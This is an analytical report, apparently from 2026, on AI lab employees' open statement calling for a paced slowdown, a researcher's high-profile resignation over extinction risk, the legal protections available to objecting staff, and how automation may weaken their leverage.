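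The statement had 1,134 signers on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. Support varied among three companies on the first evening, according to figures from Andrew Trask that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signers | Employees listed on LinkedIn | Share |
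|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn lists staff imperfectly and includes people who do no research. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Senior signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent.

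Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier". Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language and that he had discussed the need to pace AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement was an unusual protest because the signers were asking the government to act on their employers' behalf as well as their own, and many of them ran the companies concerned. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of whether staff can make executives do something they oppose. Still, almost a quarter of the first-day signers withheld their names, so some may have thought signing was risky.

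One signer, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race between companies to the Manhattan Project. He warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

Critics thought the statement too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, accused the signers of "softpedaling". He said engineers who feared that a bridge might collapse would not start by describing how much it could improve people's commutes. He also thought "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. Thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but defended it because it allowed people who disagreed about the danger to sign, and The Decoder noted that the signers did disagree. The vague wording won the statement more support but made it easier for an official to agree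 without committing to anything.

The US government seems never to have answered the statement directly, but its attitude became clear in September, when Amodei, Altman and other executives called for a coordinated slowdown. President Trump called the danger "a hoax", and on 14 September CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported that he thought the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". He saw AI mainly as a race against China. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, told the companies to slow down on their own if their models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

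OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some of their own work that year, so Sacks had a point. But the signers had asked for help with a different problem, which was how a company that slows down can be sure its rivals will too. The voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September fell well short of an international system for pacing AI.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there. He had previously spent longer at OpenAI, where he specialised in the first stage of training models. In a post on X, he wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that the companies were "gambling with our lives".

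*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the reaction to Coxon's post with reactions to earlier resignations. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million views in two days. Leike and Sharma had both worked on safety, and Leike's message was nearly identical to Coxon's, so neither Coxon's rank nor his argument explains the difference.

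Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more willing to listen. Most Americans had turned against the rapid construction of data centres that year, and the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed many people. He also cites the "availability cascade", developed by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Because a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence for or against his claim.

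Support from other insiders is better evidence, at least of what they believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" (Fortune, 2026) and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, and Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team for the evaluator METR in August, also backed Coxon's account.

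Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he could no longer profit from a rise in the company's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Critics objected to the way Coxon publicised his resignation from Anthropic. Some supporters of faster AI development saw a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the largest companies, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Coxon said that he had decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. They quickly amplified his statements. Some of them worked at nonprofits with funders connected to the effective altruism movement.

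The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more measured in his criticism in his newsletter, Interconnects. He notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and suspects that Coxon also asked advocacy groups to spread the message. He calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and normal practice, and doesn't believe it was a mass political campaign. He objects mainly to the message, because he thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing and worries that the episode has pushed people in AI towards the extremes and made more moderate risks harder to discuss.

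The evidence supports Lambert's account of the publicity better than the theory of a plot. Preparation can explain why a newspaper had the story ready, but it hardly explains why so many strangers shared it. Obsolete, another newsletter, similarly argues that the AI industry would have a much better image if a fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day. Seeking advice and publicity does not make a warning insincere, though advocates did help to spread this one.

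Coxon's effect on decisions is harder to establish. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, and Amodei published a call for a slowdown on 12 September. Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But he had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks before Coxon resigned, so Coxon probably affected the timing of Amodei's essay more than its argument. Another Fortune article (2026) observed that Coxon had aimed his main appeal at fellow researchers, urging them to consider calling for "different conditions". Executives and legislators therefore had no specific demand to accept or refuse.

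### The legal position of an employee who objects

Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets and was saying in public what researchers already discussed in private. The distinction matters legally because an employee's contract normally forbids disclosing confidential information, both during the job and afterwards. A non-disparagement clause also forbids criticising the company, even with publicly known facts. Someone who has not signed one can say that AI is dangerous, but may be sued for publishing the test results that led them to think so.

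In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, objected to confidentiality agreements in an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that the agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", as quoted in The Hill. A few weeks earlier, after public criticism, OpenAI had dropped exit terms under which departing staff could lose their vested shares if they did not agree to stay silent.

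AI for Less Suffering summarises four principles that the signers asked companies to accept. Companies would not use non-disparagement terms to suppress concerns about risk. They would set up an anonymous way to report such concerns, and they would let staff criticise the company to regulators and the public. They would not punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other methods had failed. The last request was the most ambitious, because the employee would decide when the other methods had failed.

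California has since put part of this into law with SB 53, a 2025 statute that covers the most advanced AI models and took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger, or from using contracts to silence them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the statute, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a risk that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and inform their directors every quarter.

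These protections have large gaps. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon worked on training models, so he might not have qualified. The protections apply to reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the matter, but not to disclosures to a newspaper. The statute also excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would give little help to a Google engineer who objects to a lawful military use of Gemini.

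Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law to the government or a superior. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation. In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects contractors and former staff, and can protect someone who goes public if official channels fail or the danger is imminent.

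All three depend on a suspected breach of law, whereas most of the protests since 2018 concerned decisions that were probably legal. An employee who thinks a legal release is reckless can use SB 53's provision on substantial danger if their job qualifies. Otherwise, they have to rely on the company's own policies. Speaking out about classified military work is riskier still, because unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. An employee who wins a retaliation case may win only long after the release they objected to.

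### Bargaining power through the threat to leave

A company that depends on a few hundred people with rare skills has reason to listen to them, even if they have no veto. Google's retreat from Maven is the best evidence for this. Only about a dozen people had left, but nearly 4,000 had signed the letter, which suggested that more might leave. The restrictions on internal communication that Laura Nolan described also suggest that management took the threat seriously.

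Resigning is a serious sacrifice for the employee, however, and a company can usually manage without one person. Anthropic is not known to have changed any plan because it lost Coxon. A threat to resign is also more persuasive when the employee can find similar work under better conditions elsewhere. In 2018, an engineer who disliked military work could look for a competitor that did not do it. By May 2026, most of Google's main rivals had accepted the same military terms, with Anthropic the notable exception.

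Automation could weaken the threat further. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code, and the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" expected companies to automate AI research soon. If they are right, their employers may need far fewer of them within a few years. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said automation had already made it harder to organise the kind of resistance that ended Google's part in Maven.

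Automation may not affect every employee's influence equally. Writing code is only part of research, and Lambert argues that people will remain a bottleneck in building models and in deciding how to use a company's resources. If he is right, the few people who direct the automated work could become harder to replace even as other engineers lose influence. But they are also the most likely to be executives or to hold many shares, so they may have less reason to threaten to leave.

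Coxon's case suggests that staff have a second source of influence, which depends less on being hard to replace. Reporters and politicians listened to him because he had worked inside two leading companies. Staff who remained after automation would still have that credibility, but there would be fewer of them to notice problems. Automation would also make their access to information more important, since a former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date.
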